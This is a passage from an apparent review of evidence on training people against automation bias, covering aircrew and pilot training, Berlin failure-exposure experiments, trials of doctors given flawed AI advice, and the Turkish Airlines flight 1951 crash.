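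The word "cannot" also goes beyond what anyone had tested. The students heard an explanation and practised for five minutes. They received no feedback on their own biased decisions, unlike players of the computer games that reduced other biases in experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. The failure of brief instruction does not show that longer training with feedback would also fail.

The review has better evidence for its claim that expertise does not make people immune to automation bias. In experiments besides those by Mosier and colleagues, pilots were less likely to detect engine malfunctions when automation helped them than when they did the task by hand. Air traffic controllers likewise detected fewer conflicts between aircraft when they had automated support. These professionals had not received special training against the bias, so the results show only that ordinary expertise is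 not a substitute for such training.

### Teaching pilots to judge the machine's output

Instructors can teach pilots more about the automation instead of teaching them about their own biases. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued in 1996 that pilots need to learn how systems work as well as how to operate them. A pilot who doesn't understand how a computer normally behaves will find it hard to notice a subtle failure. Bender (2025) suggested, among other things, dedicated, in-depth lessons on automation concepts and more consistent teaching by the instructors who train pilots to fly on instruments. Such lessons could teach pilots where an aid is weak, but testing whether they reduce commission or omission errors requires an experiment with a faulty aid.

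A recent military trial took a narrower approach and trained the judgment people need to check a machine's proposals. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, studied 40 military aircrew with an average age of about 24. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and flew a simulated fighter at low altitude for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a proposal attributed to an accompanying drone appeared in the cockpit. It showed a target and a reference point and stated where one lay relative to the other. Half of these statements were wrong, and the participant had up to ten seconds to judge whether each was correct.

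After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer, judging 160 similar proposals. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right, and a compass on the screen helped them see why. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
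| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

Errors fell by 23 percentage points in the trained group and by 8 points in the untrained group, a statistically significant difference. The trained participants also became faster, so they did not gain accuracy by taking more time. Both groups found the second flight somewhat less demanding than the first, but the training did not add to this effect.

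Before the training, both groups did about as well as if they had guessed. Half the statements were wrong, so a person who answered at random or accepted every statement would err about 50% of the time. Telling these aircrew to verify the drone's statements would probably have achieved little, because they could not yet do so reliably within ten seconds. Training gave many of them the ability to check, which people cannot gain just by knowing about a bias or feeling responsible.

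The trial did not test protection against automation bias. A drone that is wrong half the time gives people little reason to become complacent, unlike an autopilot that works for thousands of hours. The untrained group was also given no other activity in place of the training, and the second flight came only a day later. Most importantly, Hurault and colleagues combined two kinds of error: accepting a wrong proposal and rejecting a correct one. After training, participants made an average of 2.5 errors in ten proposals, five of which were wrong. They might have accepted half of the wrong proposals and rejected none of the correct ones, or accepted none of the wrong ones and rejected half of the correct ones. Only separate figures for the two kinds of error, before and after training, would show whether the aircrew had become less likely to follow the machine when it was wrong.

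## Warning people compared with letting them see the aid fail

In a series of experiments between about 2006 and 2012, psychologists in Berlin warned everyone who used an aid that it could fail and told them to check its output. They also let some participants see the aid make real errors before the failure used to test them. The experiments therefore measure what seeing errors adds to the warning and instruction, not what the warning and instruction achieve by themselves.

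### The spacecraft task

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within set limits automatically. When a valve or sensor occasionally failed, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named a cause and recommended a repair, which took a minute and worked only if the diagnosis was right. Participants also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could not give the aid their full attention.

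Participants could always check the aid's diagnosis against the system's own data. But the tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent changes stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and disappeared after ten seconds. The computer could therefore record which data each person had opened before ordering a repair. The researchers compared this record with a list of the data needed to check the diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the lists for a later version of the task. The simplest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system.

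These lists provide the standard of necessary checking that Moray found missing from much research on complacency. In one experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened less and less of the data that was useful but not necessary, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary data. They had mostly become more efficient, though a count of clicks alone would have made them look increasingly complacent.

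### Wrong diagnoses during training

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an early experiment with 24 participants. All the participants were warned that the aid could be wrong, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen these errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it.

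Five errors are too few to show whether seeing the aid fail prevented any. If each group had 12 people, the difference could have been statistically significant only if all five errors came from the warned group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing failures increases checking than that it stops people from following wrong advice.

### Missed alarms during training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied omission errors in the same way, with 23 engineering students. During training, the aid reported all ten faults to one group but missed two of the ten for the other. Students in the second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they received feedback as well as experience of the aid's failures.

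The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

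The 80% is apparently only eight students out of ten, and the 18.2% only two out of 11. Even so, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction less than 1% of the time.

The warned students knew during the test that the aid could miss a fault, yet most of them failed to react in time when it first missed one. After seeing that failure, they did almost as well as the exposed students on the second missed fault. The exposed students overlooked both faults at the same rate, so the warned students probably did not improve just because the second fault was easier to notice. Researchers call this a first-failure effect, meaning that people are least prepared for an aid's error when they have never seen it make one. Failure exposure lets people experience that first failure safely in training.

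Skitka's bias training, by contrast, reduced students' commission errors in simulated flight but not their omission errors. Exposure to missed alarms seems to have reduced omission errors because it led students to check data more often while the aid gave no alarm. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, the exposed students opened data about 19 times a minute and the warned students about 14 times, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

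*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Practice with an aid that failed made the Berlin students check more. This result is compatible with the paper's conclusion if "simple practice" means practice with an aid that works, which may even teach people that checking is unnecessary.

### One function at a time

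The exposed students did not become more careful with the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened an average of about 60% of the data relevant to checking each diagnosis, although the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check.

This is better evidence on whether the lesson transferred than the 74% who followed the wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, only the exposed students had seen the aid fail, but by the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, the warned students had also experienced two missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues also cite earlier work from their group that found the reverse pattern. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the data more often while the aid was silent.

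The students had some reason to make this distinction, because every diagnosis they saw in training was correct, even when the aid had missed other faults. Bahner and colleagues think it is good that people can distrust one function of a system and trust another, since this is part of calibrated reliance. But it leaves people unprotected against errors of a kind they have not met, so the researchers recommend that training include failures of every function. For prescribing software, that would mean practising with dangerous medicines that the software fails to flag as well as with false alarms about safe ones.

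Muir and Moray, however, found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to others. A hospital therefore can't assume that showing staff one failure will make them careful in general, or that they will still trust the software's better functions as much as before.

A student's usual amount of checking predicted commission errors much better than the type of training did. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant data during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. The students who checked more may also have been more able or motivated, so the difference does not prove that making the others check more would have protected them.

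### Looking without seeing

Some students opened all the data they needed to see that the aid was wrong and still followed it. In the missed-alarm experiment, this was true of about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis. The share was higher in an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 students followed it. Eleven of those students had opened all the necessary data. The fault was not especially difficult to identify, since 13 of 14 students without an aid did so correctly.

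The students who caught the error slowed down over each piece of data, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were still checking but no longer paying attention. The timing alone cannot establish this, because people naturally stop to examine a contradiction once they notice it. The extra time may be a result of catching the error rather than its cause.

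The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 88 students and questioned them as soon as they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it, and five of these had opened all the necessary data. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth remembered all the contradictory data but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their memory.

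These false memories resemble the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire. The students probably didn't pay enough attention to take in the low reading, because it is hard to see why they would otherwise have ordered the wrong repair a moment later. But they may have seen it and remembered it wrongly after accepting the diagnosis, and the evidence comes from only four people.

All five students showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, but only one seems to have knowingly disregarded the evidence. Judging by their clicks, the other four had followed the instruction to verify. A hospital that audited which records its doctors opened would find nothing wrong with checks like theirs. Asking doctors to write down what a record showed before they accepted the software's advice would test whether they had read it.

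### How long the effect lasts

The experiment with 88 students also tested whether the effect of seeing the aid fail wears off. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, while the others saw only correct ones until the critical wrong diagnosis. That came after either 30 minutes and five correct diagnoses, or two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported the same results two years before the longer article, so the two are not independent confirmations.

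| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 30 minutes | After two hours |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier made the commission error (20.5%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 3% in the researchers' test. It is about 5% in an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers.

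Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who worked for 30 minutes. After two hours, three students who had not seen the aid fail earlier made the error, compared with two who had. The groups are too small to show that the protection had faded, but the results don't support the idea that it lasted.

The data on checking are more encouraging. Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary data, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap did not shrink significantly, and the extra checking took no measurable extra time. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students continued to check after it had recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. If so, trainers can get people to check an aid without leaving them permanently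 suspicious of it. But both groups checked almost everything, so these students had little room to improve.

Two hours is also very short compared with a career, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally develop over months and years. Their aid failed far more often than most software professionals use. In the missed-alarm experiment, it failed on 2 of 10 faults in training and 3 of 14 in the test. A doctor who sees two failures in a morning's training and then none for six months may reasonably decide that the training exaggerated the danger.

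The students had also spent about four hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand, and the data always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. Seeing the aid fail gave them a reason to use that skill. It would do less for someone who cannot judge the evidence, like the untrained aircrew who could not tell whether a drone's statements were right. Medical evidence is often ambiguous, so a doctor who has learned to expect errors may see them where there are none. Neither the missed-alarm experiment nor the one with 88 students includes figures on how often exposed students rejected correct diagnoses, which would be a sign of algorithm aversion.

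### Seeing AI advice fail

People can also learn from a language model's errors if someone tells them the right answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received the correct answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers note that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use. People mostly ask a language model about things they do not know, so they have trouble noticing its errors. Even a bad outcome, such as an unsuccessful job application, may have many causes besides the model's advice.

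In the Berlin task, an incorrect repair left the fault in place and the alarm on, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months, if ever. Using a fallible AI for a long time is therefore not the same as seeing it fail, because the user may mistake many of its errors for successes.

Errors that people have to recognise by themselves may do little to change how much they respond to an AI afterwards. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of and they barely changed their minds. On the next task, they moved their estimate in response to the AI in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. But most of these events involved people who seldom responded to the AI anyway. Adjusting for differences between participants and other factors shrank the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which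 could easily be chance. The distance people moved towards the AI's recommendation did fall by a small but statistically significant amount.

People may adapt only partly when an AI becomes less reliable during a task. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that performance fell sharply after the quality of the AI's advice dropped, then partly recovered. The first-failure effect in Berlin was similar, but the warned students there almost caught up with the exposed ones after a single failure.

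The same researchers tested misleading advice in a professional dermatology task and found that it reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. On average, participants who started with a correct answer kept it against wrong advice about 85% of the time, but those who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice only about 10% of the time. They had not gone through failure exposure, so the result does not show how it would affect them. But if the AI is usually right, a group like this is hurt more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, and showing them more of the AI's failures could make that worse. In a separate art task with non-experts, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

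## Experiments with doctors

More experienced airline pilots made more omission errors, but in most studies of doctors, those with more training or experience followed wrong advice less often. Even very experienced doctors still followed some of it, and several studies do not show whether senior doctors judge a machine's advice better or just pay less attention to it.

### What experience changes

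Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can cause omission errors even in professional mammogram readers. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that readers without such software detected 46% of a set of cancers, while readers whose software had left those cancers unmarked detected only 21%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent eye-tracking study that found a similar drop with AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Both studies compared aided with unaided reading, so the drop measures the harm done when the software fails to mark a cancer. But the eye-tracking study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

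In a mammography experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that experience helped radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but the benefit was mostly limited to the very experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 19.8% for the inexperienced. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital with a fairly accurate AI would see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists until the AI made a mistake.

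Experience can also reduce errors by making doctors less responsive to any advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour-cell estimates, pathologists with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. But the researchers measured dependence by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, whether or not it was right. A pathologist who ignored the AI completely would therefore be rated as independent, despite missing every correction it offered. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first one. They relied on it more under time pressure. Harmful reversals were no more frequent then, but they led to larger errors.

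A small study of autism diagnosis shows the same ambiguity. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked each clinician to judge four children's case records, two of them with the help of software that underlines relevant behaviours and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did in 66.67% of cases.

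Those percentages describe only ten decisions. The clinicians made 42 decisions with the software and got 57.14% of them right. The only whole numbers that fit all the published percentages are 0 of 4 for the trainees and 4 of 6 for the trained clinicians. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The wrong suggestions also concerned only two children, so the result depends heavily on how difficult those two cases were.

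With correct suggestions, the trainees were right in 68.75% of cases and the fully trained clinicians in 56.25%. The trained clinicians did no better when the software was right than when it was wrong, so its suggestions seem to have hardly influenced them. This protected them from bad suggestions but also kept them from benefiting from good ones. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training to reduce automation bias, but none of their participants had formal education in AI, so the study did not test such training.

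A simulation of breast-imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much larger benefit from experience. It compared junior and senior radiology residents and reported an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of the senior group. At that ratio, if the junior residents made errors in half of their decisions, the senior residents would make errors in about 8%. The estimate comes from only 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images, and such large effects from small samples usually shrink in repeat studies.

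Experts may also be less prone to automation bias in their own work than in some experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that had found automation bias with four that had not. Five of the studies that found it had recruited online crowd workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with medical knowledge an unfamiliar job, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The evidence of bias was much weaker in three studies where experts did their own kind of task, and all four studies that found no bias were also of this type. The survey's counts don't quite add up, but the pattern is clear.

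Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that people with no stake in a task don't bother to review the AI's recommendations properly. That would fit the effort explanation of automation bias. But most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis, so the difficulty of the task may account for part of the difference. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were experts doing familiar work, yet they were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Familiar work and professional skill probably reduce the bias but don't reliably remove it.

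### Twenty hours of AI training

A doctor can be skilled at reading mammograms without knowing how AI fails. According to Healthcare Dive's summary of a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Nearly 67% of the clinicians had not known that a model could be biased in this way. The researchers suggested that limited AI literacy might be one reason clinicians failed to reject the bad recommendations. To establish that, they would have needed to show that clinicians who knew about such models resisted the advice better.

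Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested doctors who did have such knowledge. They posted *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* in 2025 and published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 participants were registered doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the training had to include hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

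This was AI-literacy training, and its published description lists no lesson on automation bias and no practice session with deliberately wrong diagnoses from the model. A doctor may learn to evaluate a model's answer when asked to, but still not do so when the answer looks plausible and five more cases are waiting.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the model's recommendations unchanged and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

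| Average over all six cases | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The two rows largely measure the same thing. Under the scoring rule in the registration, the most accurate first-choice diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis, correct piece of evidence or correct next step earned one. If doctors could earn one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence per diagnosis, the maximum was 30, with 60% from the first choice. On that assumption, about three quarters of the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores came from the first-choice diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), a plan registered before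 the trial began, gave the first choice at most two points, or about 9% of the total. The trial therefore gives good evidence that wrong advice led doctors to the wrong diagnosis, but much less evidence about how it affected the rest of their reasoning.

The averages also understate the effect of wrong advice, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, their scores on the other three differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the difference among them was about 40 points.

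On the same assumption about the three unaltered cases, doctors in the group with errors still chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some of the doctors who chose correctly had presumably not read the advice, while others must have read and rejected it. The course may have helped them reject it, or they may have relied on medical knowledge they already had.

### What the trial can say about training

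Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that doctors with AI-literacy training still make commission errors, but not whether the training reduces them. Untrained doctors given the same flawed advice might have scored 60%, which would mean that the course prevented a lot of harm, or 73%, which would mean that it made no difference. They might even have scored 80%, because doctors who had never learned to use ChatGPT would have consulted it less. The trial's results are compatible with all three. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

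Training could plausibly make matters worse. A course in writing prompts teaches doctors to get more out of a model, and doctors who find the model useful may trust it more. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly gave some trained doctors access to GPT-4o and others only conventional resources. Among the 58 doctors who finished, the average score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training, the median score was only 76% with access to GPT-4, compared with 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

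The Pakistani doctors and those in Goh's trial differed in many ways besides the course, so comparing them doesn't show that the course taught doctors to use good advice, or that it would make them equally receptive to bad advice. The doctors in Goh's trial scored far higher without AI, for example, so they had less room to improve. The Pakistani researchers interpret their result as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but their comparison doesn't support this, because the doctors without access to the model had taken the same course.

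Qazi's trial also had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT. The 14-point gap between flawed and unchanged advice therefore measures how much the errors changed the doctors' scores, and part of it comes from losing the help that the unchanged advice provided. If unaided doctors would have scored as low on these cases as unaided doctors did in the earlier trial, then even advice with errors in half the cases would have raised scores on average. The cases and the scoring may have differed too much for this comparison, but the trial doesn't prove that doctors are safer without ChatGPT.

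### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial. They argued that wrong information from a human colleague also misleads doctors, so the doctors' errors may not reflect any special deference to machines. They added that training should not aim to make doctors sceptical of all AI advice.

We can't settle the first point from this trial, because nobody in it received the same wrong diagnosis from a person. Other experiments have made that comparison. In one, described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine looked at chest X-rays accompanied by advice. Some of the advice was right and some was wrong, and the researchers attributed it to either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians whichever source they believed it came from.

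In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave advice more weight when they thought it came from a prognostic algorithm than when they thought it came from another clinician. This need not be a mistake, because an algorithm that estimates how soon patients will die may well deserve more weight than a colleague's guess. In Klingbeil's trust game, too, advice labelled as an AI's swayed people more than advice labelled as an expert's. How much of the effect is specific to machines seems to depend on the task and on what people believe about the two sources.

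Whether a doctor would also have believed a colleague makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis, but it matters for training. If doctors follow plausible advice from any source, teaching them about machines addresses only part of the problem, and they may need practice in weighing advice in general. Software errors can also do more damage than a colleague's, even if doctors believe both for the same reasons. Software repeats a mistake to every doctor who asks about the same kind of case, whereas a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few.

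Training doctors to be more sceptical of all AI advice can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an AI gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong advice in 100. A course that lowers doctors' acceptance of the wrong advice from 60% to 40% prevents 20 errors. If it also makes them reject an extra 3% of the correct advice, it adds 27 errors, assuming they would have got those cases wrong by themselves. The net result is seven more errors.

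Qazi's trial does not show that its doctors had become too sceptical. Those given unchanged advice scored 84.9%, so they are unlikely to have rejected many correct recommendations. But the trial gave one group advice that was wrong half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so its result is not a good reason to train doctors for an AI that unreliable. The course aimed to teach critical evaluation, which is closer to what Zwaan and her co-authors want than general distrust is.

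### Courses without an untaught group

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a study of 185 second-year medical students, has a similar gap. The students first attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then worked through a case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, leaving 94 with no change. Students who had done badly before consulting the AI gained the most.

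Of the students whose accuracy changed, 26 (29%) became less accurate, even though they had just heard a lecture on the AI's limitations. The study had no comparison group that missed the lecture, so we can't tell whether the percentage would have been higher without it. Some of the 26 might also have changed their rankings for the worse without the chatbot.

Students whose accuracy had changed, whether it had improved or worsened, rated the AI's influence on them higher than students whose accuracy had stayed the same. So they could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. They could not learn whether it had helped in a particular case from a lecture on the general limits of AI.

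Courses can also make doctors more favourable to AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a course designed for them. After the course, they scored higher on clinical scenarios and rated the AI as more accurate in assisting with diagnosis and treatment. The higher opinion may have been justified. But scores and trust would probably also rise if the course taught doctors to accept more advice, good and bad, and an overall score cannot rule this out. The study had no comparison group of untaught doctors, so practice with the test may also explain some of the rise in scores. The participants were volunteers, and the analysis covered only those who finished both tests, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

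*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students, which varied whether they had AI during training, diagnostic work or both. The AI tutored students in diagnosis but did not teach them about automation bias, so the experiment measures the value of AI as a teacher and assistant and doesn't test whether warning students about automation bias helps.

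A direct test of a course would have to randomly assign who takes it. But all the doctors in Qazi's trial had AI training, as did all 72 in a later trial of behavioural nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Skitka's experiment with students and the parallel study of pilots made the right kind of comparison, but in simulated cockpits about 25 years ago.

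Such a trial might need only about 135 doctors. Suppose a course prevented a third of the harm from flawed advice, roughly the reduction in commission errors that bias training achieved with Skitka's students. In a trial like Qazi's, the scores of trained and untrained doctors would then differ by about 4.7 points. If scores varied as much as they did in Qazi's trial, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with 135 doctors, but only about a 36% chance with 44. They would need more doctors to find out whether the course also made doctors reject good advice, because that effect might be smaller but still matter a great deal if the AI is usually right.

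### Physicians who kept believing the labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors could learn from their own patients' outcomes when an AI is wrong. They ran two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to an invented drug for an invented disease. The participants saw 30 patients of each kind, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

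Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

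| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients with the "highly sensitive" label, although they had seen treated patients of both kinds recover equally often. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this one predicted how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. A course that made doctors less favourable towards AI might therefore do little to change what they prescribe.

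The ratings contain a second error, which may have nothing to do with AI. The scores of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70%, the recovery rate among treated patients. The physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without comparing them with the untreated. In the second experiment, they followed the label and left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little of the comparison evidence that would have shown the drug to be useless. But this second error can't explain why they rated the drug lower for the other patients, since treated patients in that group recovered just as often.

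In the Berlin experiments, students checked an aid more after seeing it fail, but anyone who looked at the data could see those failures. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, no single patient's outcome could prove the AI wrong, because some "highly sensitive" patients would fail to recover even if the label were right. To discover the error, a physician had to remember the outcomes of 60 patients and compare recovery rates across four groups.

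Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. Doctors normally work with classifications tested on far more patients than one doctor will ever see, and they are trained not to abandon a protocol after a few surprising cases. The participants knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history to consult. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, and they probably assumed it was validated. A doctor with a real patient would have much more information to challenge a label with.

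This defence is stronger for the first few patients than for the last. After 60 patients, the physicians had enough evidence to doubt the classification, and their ratings of the drug should have reflected that evidence even if they kept following the labels out of caution. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so a medical qualification offered no obvious protection. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with experience in clinical research might do better, because they are used to comparing treated with untreated patients. That skill is different from knowing about automation bias, and a trial could teach it to some doctors and not to others.

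## What accidents and everyday practice show

Airline pilots have had lessons on automation for decades, but most explain how to operate the equipment, and few deal with people's tendency to over-rely on it. The pilots' record is therefore weak evidence of whether training against over-reliance works.

### What airlines teach

Airlines once expected pilots to know an aircraft almost well enough to build it. According to Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, airlines later saved training time by teaching only what a pilot could see, touch or affect. That left out most of the software that was becoming common in cockpits.

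By 1989 the US airlines' trade association was warning of a gap between how automated systems were designed and how their users were prepared. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after its crew and its autopilot took conflicting actions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) discussed the crash and recommended, as Dekker quotes it, that training cover how the automation works, which mode it is in, how to manage workload and what difficulties other crews had met. Airlines gradually added lessons on automation to simulator exercises and to crew resource management, their regular training in teamwork and communication. Dekker still considered the teaching brief and superficial.

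In 2013 a working group of regulators and industry reported that some pilots depended too heavily on automation and could be unwilling to take over from it. The group wanted airline policies to stress that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times, according to Cox in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. The FAA issued an alert on manual flying in the same year and required more manual flying in training.

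Pilots also learn a great deal about automation outside the classroom. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown with it for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of their learning came from ordinary flights, where they rarely see automation fail.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

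On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737 and was training a first officer who had 44. A third pilot was there to help monitor the flight.

The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed -8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, therefore reduced power as if the aircraft were about to land. The autopilot, which used the working right altimeter, kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

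The crew had noticed a problem with the left altimeter and had the right autopilot switched on. Boeing's manuals and training material did not mention that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was on. The manuals also had no procedure for altimeter errors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. All three pilots died, so nobody could ask them what they thought, but Dekker infers that they believed they had isolated the fault.

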